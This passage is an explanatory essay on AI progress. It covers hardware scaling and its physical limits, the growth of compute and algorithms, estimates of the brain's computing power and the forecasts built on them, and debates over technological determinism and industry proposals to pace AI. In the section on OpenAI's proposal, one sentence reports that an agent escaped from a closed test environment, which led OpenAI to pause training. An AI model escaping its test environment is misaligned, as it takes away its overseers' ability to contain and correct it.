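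The scales show that AI has improved quickly and is strongest where a computer can check the answer. They differ most in how they treat independence. DeepMind's scale separates autonomy from performance, so a system that solves hard problems only when a person asks can reach the top level. On OpenAI's scale, the same system would not qualify as an agent and would be far from doing the work of an organisation. Anthropic's graph also depends on who leads the work, so a company could keep its figure low by having people direct a very capable model at every step.

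## Hardware progress, its physical limits and the comparison with the brain

Frontier models have moved up these scales partly because developers keep training them with more compute. For about thirty years, engineers could make computers faster and more efficient just by shrinking their parts. This largely stopped working in the mid-2000s, and most of the growth in AI's compute has since come from other sources, especially higher spending. This change matters for an old method of forecasting AI by estimating when computers will match the brain.

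### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

A transistor is an electrical switch, and a modern chip holds billions of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he lowered the rate to a doubling every two years. This is Moore's law, which the chip industry also used to plan its work. The law describes the number of transistors and doesn't imply that they get faster.

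The speed came from Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. Suppose engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions, and the voltage that drives it, by the same number k:

1. Its capacitance C, the charge it holds per volt, falls by a factor of k.
2. Each switch takes energy proportional to C × V², where V is the voltage, so the energy falls by k³.
3. The transistor can switch k times as often.
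4. Power is the energy per switch times the number of switches a second, so it falls by k².
5. Engineers can fit k² times as many transistors in the same area, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

If k is 1.4, the new chip has twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so it can do about 2.8 times as much calculation using the same power.

But the voltage couldn't keep falling, because transistors leak a little current even when they are off. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, this leakage grows tenfold each time engineers lower the switching threshold by 60 millivolts, so lowering it by a fifth of a volt increases leakage about 2,000 times. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites figures showing that leakage rose from about 0.01% of the power used for switching, when the smallest features were 1 micrometre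 wide, to roughly 10% when they were 0.1 micrometres wide.

Here is what one round of shrinking does with and without a lower voltage, again with k = 1.4:

| Multiplied by | Voltage also falls | Same voltage, faster switching | Same voltage, same speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switching speed | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Heat per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

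Without a lower voltage, the chip runs hotter even if its transistors switch no faster. Chipmakers therefore mostly stopped raising clock speeds. In 2004, Intel sold a desktop processor that ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip released in 2022, runs at 1.83 billion.

### What replaced faster clocks

Chipmakers turned to parallel chips, which do many calculations at once. These chips only help with work that can be split into pieces, but they suit neural networks very well, because running a neural network mostly means multiplying and adding large tables of numbers.

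Neural networks also tolerate rounding, so chips can run them with shorter numbers. The circuitry for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 4-bit multiplier could in principle be a sixteenth the size of a 16-bit one. According to Nvidia, its 2026 chip, Rubin, does 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits and 3.5 × 10^16 at 4 bits, nearly nine times as many. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further.

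Better packaging lets manufacturers join several pieces of silicon, called dies, into one chip. Rubin has 336 billion transistors on two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, while the H100 has 80 billion on one. This fourfold increase in four years matches Moore's law, but the number of transistors per die only doubled, and the rest of the increase came from adding the second die.

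Finally, AI companies connect more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power use doubled every year. At those rates, performance doubles four times in three years and power use doubles three times, so better energy efficiency accounts for only one of the four performance doublings. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips that cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

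### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. That lowers the bit's entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much, which they do as heat. The minimum heat is

E = k_B × T × ln 2

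where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

According to Nvidia's figures, a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips does 1.4 × 10^21 operations a second at 4-bit precision. Each operation therefore takes about 7 × 10^−14 joules, or about 25 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. But an operation involves more than one bit, and Ho and colleagues think it needs at least 30 or so transistor switches. If each switch erased a bit, the site would still use about 800,000 times the minimum energy.

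The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid it. A computer that adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5 has lost its inputs. If it keeps the 2 as well, it can recover the 3, and nothing has been erased. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that such reversible computations have no known minimum energy use when run on circuits designed to recycle their energy. Chip designers already use a little of this approach, and a resonant clock circuit in a 2012 processor cut its energy use by 24%. But nobody sells a large reversible computer, and the designs would have to change a great deal.

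### The nearer limit

Ordinary chips will stop improving long before they reach the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues estimated where for CMOS, the technology in nearly all of today's chips. A transistor that used only the minimum energy would keep flipping because of random heat, and reliability probably requires 10 to 100 times as much. Chips also have to charge the wires between transistors, which now takes more energy than the switching itself. The energy per operation is therefore

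E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The paper gives each quantity a range. The last column takes the middle of each on a logarithmic scale:

| Quantity | Range | Middle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J | 1.7 × 10^−19 J |
| N, switches (and wires charged) per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| C, capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 F | 6.3 × 10^−11 F |
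| L, average length of wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

With the middle values, switching takes 5.2 × 10^−17 joules and the wires take 5.5 × 10^−17. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations from the ranges, and their average was about twice that total, at 2.1 × 10^−16 joules for a 4-bit operation. This is roughly 74,000 times the Landauer limit for one bit, but only about 335 times below what the Rubin site uses. In their own comparison, which used the H100 chip alone at 16 bits, they found room for a 207-fold improvement.

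CMOS would reach the limit after a 335-fold gain in efficiency, or 8.4 doublings. Epoch AI says that the efficiency of leading chips grows about 40% a year, which would double it in about two years, but also that it doubles every 2.7 years. The slower rate better fits Epoch AI's example of a 2024 chip that does three times as much per watt as one from 2020. CMOS would reach the limit in about 23 years at the slower rate and about 17 at the faster one.

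The estimate could easily be off by a factor of five, which would move the date by about six years either way. It also assumes optimistic engineering. The most favourable case has the capacitance of wires falling tenfold, although it hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. Under the industry's roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. CMOS progress could therefore slow well before the 2040s, although the calculation does not apply to reversible, optical or analogue computers.

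Energy also limits how cheap compute can get. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If chips became free but no more efficient, the total cost would fall only by a factor of about 11.

### Spending, chips and algorithms

AI developers can make a better model by spending more on training, by buying chips that do more per dollar, or by using algorithms that get more out of each calculation. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Dividing one by the other leaves about 1.4-fold a year for cheaper compute. For algorithms, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes an Epoch AI figure of about threefold a year. Together these give the growth of effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for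 how efficiently algorithms use it:

| | Growth a year | Doublings a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending on training | 3.5 times | 1.8 |
| Compute per dollar | 1.4 times | 0.5 |
| Algorithms | 3 times | 1.6 |
| Effective compute | 15 times | 3.9 |

Better hardware accounts for about an eighth of the doublings, and only part of that comes from transistors. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had about 15 billion transistors and cost $5,700. The H100 had 80 billion and cost $34,000, so buyers got slightly fewer transistors per dollar. They still got 17 times as much computation per dollar, because of designs specialised for neural networks and lower precision. The comparison understates the progress in transistors, since a large part of the H100's price was Nvidia's profit.

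Juniewicz and You report in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Performance per chip has grown 1.6-fold a year over the longer run, so roughly half of the recent growth comes from selling more chips. Companies pay for these chips with fast-growing budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026.

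Raw computing power alone may understate what new hardware can do. The same Epoch AI page reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Running an agent depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which have also improved.

The figure for algorithms is the most disputed. A 2024 study estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They replaced the improved parts of a small modern model with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying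 the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older type of network, because some of the gains overlapped.

Next they trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved more on the older LSTM network as models grew. Transformers needed about an eighth of the compute that LSTMs did to reach a fairly low standard of accuracy, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If this trend is extended to the compute levels of 2023, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text multiplies that gain by 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

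If this is right, the gains from better algorithms depend partly on spending. Someone who still trained models on 2012 budgets would have gained less than a factor of 100 from all this research, and algorithmic progress as people usually measure it would slow down if spending did. But this is a long extrapolation, since the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million adjustable values. The experiments could also account for a total gain of only 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold.

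At the other extreme, the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed to match an earlier model may fall by as much as 60-fold a year. Catching up in this way is easier than advancing the frontier, because developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore need to specify which of the two they measure.

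### The price of a given score

Users care more about the price of a good answer than the price of a calculation. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Roodman and Bye give the example of a doctoral-level science exam. In January 2025, getting 75% right cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents. The price fell 750-fold, but at the average rate it would have fallen less than 50-fold, so the example overstates the trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics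 test and only 3.2-fold for another, so the estimated rate depends heavily on the test.

Compute per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, or improves 1.3-fold a year. On its own, this would account for about 0.4 of the 3.7 halvings in a 13-fold yearly fall in price. Most of the rest has to come from smaller models that match older, larger ones, software that uses chips better, and price competition. Better memory and links between chips may make the hardware's share somewhat larger. Nvidia advertises that Rubin systems produce text at a tenth of the cost of the previous generation, but that figure is for one model under conditions the company chose.

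### More researchers for each doubling

Even the transistor part of this progress took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Transistor density grew about 35% a year throughout, but keeping up that rate took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year, halving about every ten years.

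This depends on measuring progress in percentages. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip than a doubling in 1971, so each researcher was adding more of them than ever. But percentages are the right measure for extrapolating an exponential trend, because the trend continues only if the number of transistors doubles again every two years, however hard the last doubling was. Moore's law therefore held partly because companies kept hiring researchers, and progress in AI algorithms could come to depend on hiring in the same way.

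### How many operations the brain does

Computers kept getting cheaper even so, and some researchers used the trend to date human-level AI. Their argument has three premises:

1. The brain does the equivalent of X operations a second.
2. Machines will reach X, at a price people will pay, by date Y.
3. Software as capable as the brain will then follow.

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he says that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program took about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100, or 10^9, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second for the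 whole brain.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain to chess. The check is weak because Moravec had no separate way to estimate how much of his brain Kasparov could apply.

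The retina also does more than Moravec assumed. It anticipates motion, for example, and adapts to changing light. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, points out that neural networks trained to predict its signals use 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Those networks may be wasteful, so Carlsmith gives more weight to a count of the brain's signals:

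- The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses.
- A neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second.
- Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

This assumes that most of what happens inside a neuron can be summarised with little computation. Many neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted found that reasonable, but one detailed model of a neuron would imply about 10^21 for the whole brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which by Landauer's formula can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. This gives only a loose upper bound on the brain's computation, since the brain may not work by erasing bits the way a computer does.

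Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He doesn't claim that the brain itself performs 10^15 operations per second. He compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, from which a builder can learn a sufficient number of bricks but not the minimum.

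By this estimate, one Rubin chip has enough raw speed, since it does 4 × 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. Whether the brain is more efficient depends on which end of the range is right:

| Brain's operations a second | Per joule, at 20 watts | Compared with a Rubin site at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | Site about 3 times as efficient |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | Brain about 30 times as efficient |
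| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | Brain about 3,000 times as efficient |

If the highest figure is right, the brain is about as efficient as Ho and colleagues expect CMOS ever to become, even for 4-bit arithmetic.

### When machines reached it

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers about 13 doublings. This makes date Y uncertain by 33 years at the rate compute gets cheaper, or by less than eight years at the rate the largest AI sites have been growing.

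So the date depends heavily on whether we count supercomputers or only machines that cost about $1,000. Moravec expected supercomputers to pass 10^14 instructions a second within a decade. They did, and in 2008 the American supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations a second. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He therefore based his date on when the price would fall to about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

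Moravec's forecast was about right. An H100 cost roughly $3,400 for each 10^14 operations a second in 2022, and four more years of falling prices bring this to about $1,100. These are simple operations on a specialised chip, so they are less flexible than the general instructions he had in mind.

Moravec was wrong about how much companies would spend on AI hardware. They now spend billions of dollars on it because they can train a model once and run many copies. Yet in the same paper he described a similar arrangement, in which large computers at a factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own processor, would do the learning and then pass the results on to many cheap machines.

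### Whether software follows

Moravec supported the third premise by arguing that AI had always improved when researchers got faster machines. With a million instructions a second, a program could follow a white line, and with 100 million it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text or recognised speech had also switched from hand-written rules to learning as computers became fast enough. His argument has generally held up well, since deep learning depends on large amounts of compute.

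The comparison with the brain doesn't give a date for human-level AI, though. Roadrunner had ten times Moravec's figure in 2008, and Japan's Fugaku had four times the top of Carlsmith's range in 2020, but neither year brought human-level AI. One reason, according to Carlsmith, is that training a system takes much more hardware than running it, because training involves running the system an enormous number of times. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played about five million games to learn Go.

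Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train a system as capable as a person. It used several estimates of the computation required, called anchors. Some started from the brain's speed and differed in the length of activity the system would have to learn from, ranging from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10^45 operations. Cotra averaged the anchors, projected the growth of effective compute, and got a date in the 2050s.

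That now looks late. A 2025 review by John Crox, described in Astral Codex Ten, found that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold predicted by this kind of model. Cotra's forecast of spending was close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which actually improved by 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

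The requirement was up to a trillion times the training compute of 2020. If growth is 3.6-fold a year, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes about 12. Cotra predicted a later date than this calculation gives because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so fast. When Crox put the newer figures into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, the model's predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

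Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected at the time that the anchors couldn't be trusted and expected a new method to make the calculation irrelevant. No such method has clearly emerged, although he was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s. The blogger Nostalgebraist thought the whole result depended on Moore's law continuing and mentioned the weak forecast of algorithmic progress almost in passing, but that turned out to be the more important objection. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that nobody knew well. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

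The corrected date of 2030 still depends on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most algorithmic gains come from scale, a fall in spending growth would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of physical compute, and 2030 would be too early.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1998: cheap hardware for humanlike robots | 2020s | Hardware roughly on time, robots well behind |
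| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Still open |
| Cotra, 2020: AI able to transform the economy | 2050s | Probably too late |

The middle row comes from *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which also compared the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware. Current models remain uneven, although they have more than enough raw speed by Carlsmith's central estimate. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

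Moravec's date has so far held up better than Cotra's, although her method was more careful. Part of this is luck, because two of his errors pushed his date in opposite directions. He expected computers to keep doubling in performance every year or so, which was too fast, and he expected nobody to spend heavily on imitating people, which was too cautious.

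## Social and human causes of the technical path

Better chips explain only about an eighth of the recent growth in effective compute. Most of the rest came from companies choosing to spend more and researchers looking for better algorithms, and they might have chosen differently. If nature determines the order of the stages and competition determines their pace, a map of the stages can roughly predict what comes next and when; otherwise, it only describes the path people happened to take.

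### Hard determinism, soft determinism and their rivals

Technological determinism combines two independent claims: that technology follows a path of its own, and that it largely sets the course of society. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended moderate versions of both in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). As evidence for a fixed path, he noted that different inventors often make the same invention at about the same time, that technology rarely leaps far ahead of what came before, and that experts can often predict roughly what comes next. He reasoned that each step must wait for the knowledge and manufacturing skill it requires. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed a cylinder bored more accurately than most workshops of the 1760s could manage.

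Historians distinguish hard determinism, the view that technology itself causes social change whatever people want, from soft determinism, the view that technology strongly influences society but that the economy, politics and culture also shape technology. Heilbroner, a soft determinist, thought determinism applied mainly to societies where markets had freed technical change and institutions for guiding it were still weak. Carlota Perez rejects determinism altogether, as do Narayanan and Kapoor.

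The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) argued that social groups shape technology, using the bicycle as their main example. Athletic young men liked a popular Victorian model with a huge front wheel because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men thought it was dangerous. Engineers couldn't call the design good or bad until people had settled what a bicycle was for. Makers of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, but racing cyclists didn't mind vibration, and many people found the tyre ugly. After riders started winning races on it, cyclists came to see it as a way to go faster.

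This approach, called social construction, is better at explaining why one design beats another than at explaining when a design becomes possible. The modern bicycle can go fast on small wheels because a chain gears up the rider's pedalling, so it needed a good chain whatever people thought bicycles were for.

The historian Thomas Hughes thought each side could be right at a different time. People can shape a technical system fairly easily while it is young, but it gains momentum as money, skills and careers come to depend on it. For example, the German chemical company BASF built large plants during the First World War to make ammonia at high pressure. After the war, its engineers looked for other uses for their knowledge and began making petrol from coal. Petrol from crude oil was cheaper, so in 1933 the company's successor, IG Farben, got the Nazi government to guarantee a price. If Hughes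 is right, changing the course of AI was much easier in 2015 than it is now, when spending commitments exceed $3 trillion.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that economic and military competition selects among the technologies people adopt, without anyone having to intend the outcome. People and governments adopt technologies for many reasons, but groups whose technology makes them richer or stronger tend to grow, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators. The broad direction of technology can therefore be predictable even if everyone is free to choose. Japan, for instance, kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a few decades it had railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. The long delay suggests that selection can be very slow when rivals are far away.

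### The case for inevitability

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argues for determinism in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). It claims that AI able to replace workers completely will arrive because it is so much more useful than AI that only assists them, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or leave it to someone else. Fortune reports that Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who also worked out conditions for explosive growth, came to the company from Epoch AI, as did Matthew Barnett. Mechanize's business depends on automation, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to reject it.

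Nick Bostrom had already stated a more general idea, the technological completion conjecture. Unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Put together, the case for inevitability has three premises:

1. Inventors working separately keep making the same inventions, so stopping one inventor doesn't stop the invention.
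2. Someone will adopt any invention that is useful enough.
3. Rivals then have to adopt it too, or fall behind.

It follows that people can change the date at most.

Different people have often made the same invention independently. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed patent papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876. Ten years later, Charles Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France separately found the same way of extracting aluminium with electricity. The sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases of multiple discovery in 1961. Of these, 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three, and 34 had more.

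The psychologist Dean Simonton saw that chance would also produce such counts. If each possible discovery has m independent discoverers on average, then under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for chance events, the ratio of triple to double discoveries is m/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so m is about 0.85. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is then e^(−0.85), or about 43%. Another 36% have one discoverer, and 21% have more than one.

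So duplicate inventions can be common even if people miss almost half of what they could find. The calculation probably overstates how much they miss, because people stop looking once someone publishes, which hides many would-be duplicates. A later generation may also find what an earlier one missed. That is enough to defend Bostrom's conjecture, which has no deadline, but it doesn't help date the stages of technological development.

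### Technologies that people held back

People have also declined to use inventions that worked. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996 and scientists in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but there is no credible report of a cloned human, and many countries ban human cloning. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no supersonic airliner replaced it. The United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973, which ruled out many potential routes.

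Someone who believes in inevitability can answer each of these examples. A cloned child would give nobody an advantage for the twenty years it took to grow up. Germany could burn coal and gas instead of running reactors. Concorde's fuel use made tickets so expensive that most passengers preferred a cheaper seat on a slower plane. All three technologies had a good substitute or weren't very useful, whereas Mechanize expects AI that replaces workers to be enormously useful.

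This reply is reasonable but can easily become circular. If a technology counts as useful only when people adopt it, then the claim that people adopt useful technologies is true by definition. To avoid this, a forecaster has to judge usefulness in advance, which is difficult. In the 1960s, nuclear power and supersonic travel both looked like obvious next steps.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because few technologies give a country a bigger advantage over its rivals. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Treaties, inspections and promises of protection persuaded many countries that could have built nuclear weapons not to. Sweden gave up its programme, and South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Agreements kept the number of nuclear states small, but none of the great powers gave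 up its weapons, and the strongest rivals are the ones that matter at the frontier of AI.

In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons than like Concorde. It is easier to slow than most inventions, though, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and chips that very few companies can make, so a government would know which facilities and suppliers to monitor. Mechanize's argument also allows for more choice than the essay's title suggests. If people can hasten automation, they can also delay it, and a ten-year delay could matter a great deal to anyone preparing for it.

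### Moore's law as a plan

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that Moore's law, the steadiest trend in computing, was a self-fulfilling prophecy that held partly because chipmakers believed it would and invested accordingly.

A new generation of chips requires new machines for printing circuits, new materials and new design software, mostly from different companies. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready two years early, and loses its customers if it is two years late. With a shared forecast, they all know when to be ready. In the early 1990s the American chip industry began writing its forecast as a roadmap, which later became international. It gave target dates for each part of the process and marked the problems that nobody yet knew how to solve.

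The roadmap also helps separate the effects of belief from those of physics. The 2001 edition expected transistors to keep shrinking and clock speeds to pass 20 billion cycles a second by 2016. Companies had good commercial reasons to deliver both. Transistors kept shrinking, but heat held clock speeds to around 4 billion. So a shared belief can keep an industry working towards a goal, but the industry can reach it only if physics allows.

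Within those limits, belief in the trend probably affected the pace a good deal. Keeping to the schedule took more and more researchers, and companies might not have paid for them if they had doubted that the trend would continue.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, described another human cause in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She uses the phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

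For decades, neural networks were a poor fit for the available hardware. By the 1980s, several researchers had independently found the main method for training them, but the processors of the time performed operations one after another, which suited programs made of hand-written rules much better than neural networks. Meanwhile, companies were developing graphics chips so that video games could update huge numbers of pixels at once. Drawing a scene turned out to require much the same arithmetic as running a neural network.

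In 2012 three researchers in Toronto trained a network called AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Hooker notes that at about that time one team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network to pick out cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

Without gamers to pay for those chips, deep learning would probably have arrived later, and researchers might have got further with some other method first. Hooker worries that the lottery continues. Chips designed for today's networks make very different ideas slow and expensive to test, so a better method could look worse than it is.

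The hardware lottery is weaker evidence that AI could have taken an entirely different technical path. Once companies saw what neural networks could do, they designed special chips for them. Someone might well have designed such chips even without video games, perhaps a decade later.

### Are disputes about AI really disputes about history?

If expectations helped to keep Moore's law going, they may also help to keep AI progress going. Fisher and Severini argue that if artificial general intelligence does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People who expect it have a strong reason to build it first, and their race to do so makes the belief come true.

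Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Both groups have strong and weak forms. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he treats the outcome as certain, while Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it likely. Modis is a weak skeptic because he makes long-run forecasts, as the transformationalists do, but fits a different curve. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully forecast so far ahead.

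According to Fisher and Severini, three questions separate the camps:

1. Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and would people be able to tell?
2. Over what span of time do predictions about technology make sense?
3. Will innovations outpace the bottlenecks that hold them up, keep level with them, or fall behind?

On the last question, outpacing leads to a singularity, keeping level leads to steady growth, and falling behind leads to stagnation. Fisher and Severini think that science can't prove an answer to any of the three questions. They therefore want philosophers of history, epistemologists and political theorists to join the debate. They partly blame universities for leaving it to the technology industry.

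They published this in January 2025, and results from 2026 have answered part of the question about intelligence by showing that a machine can solve famous mathematical problems that had defeated experts, whatever people mean by "real" intelligence. A skeptical argument they cite from the economist Daron Acemoglu has held up better. He thought that where nobody can say clearly what a good result is, AI has to learn from what people do and so won't outperform them. AI's poor results on judgment tasks fit this quite well, although they are improving.

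There is now also some evidence on innovations and bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up around April 2024. So AI itself isn't stagnating, but Fisher and Severini were asking about technology as a whole, and a faster rise in one field's test scores doesn't settle that question.

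How far back to look matters less now, because many of the forecasts people argue about cover only the next few years. Acemoglu won't forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead, but within that limit he could still forecast whether AI will replace the best human researchers by 2030.

Facts matter more to that dispute than Fisher and Severini's thesis suggests, but they are hard to get, for reasons that philosophers of history couldn't do much about. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes the evaluators' unusually close access to evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's research. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid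 helping competitors.

The thesis therefore holds up better for AI's long-run effects on society than for what AI can do. The call for wider expertise is still sound, because companies have begun to discuss how fast AI should advance, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

### OpenAI's proposal to agree on a pace

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they credit competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, but want deliberate choices about superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the principles that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a company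 must show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

They want a shared rule because a cautious company that acts alone may fall behind, which is close to Dafoe's argument. OpenAI had some experience of this when it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. It says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

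American AI companies had already agreed in September to voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Dario Amodei has also proposed legislation with a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

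OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p1, p2 and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)/N

perplexity = e^loss

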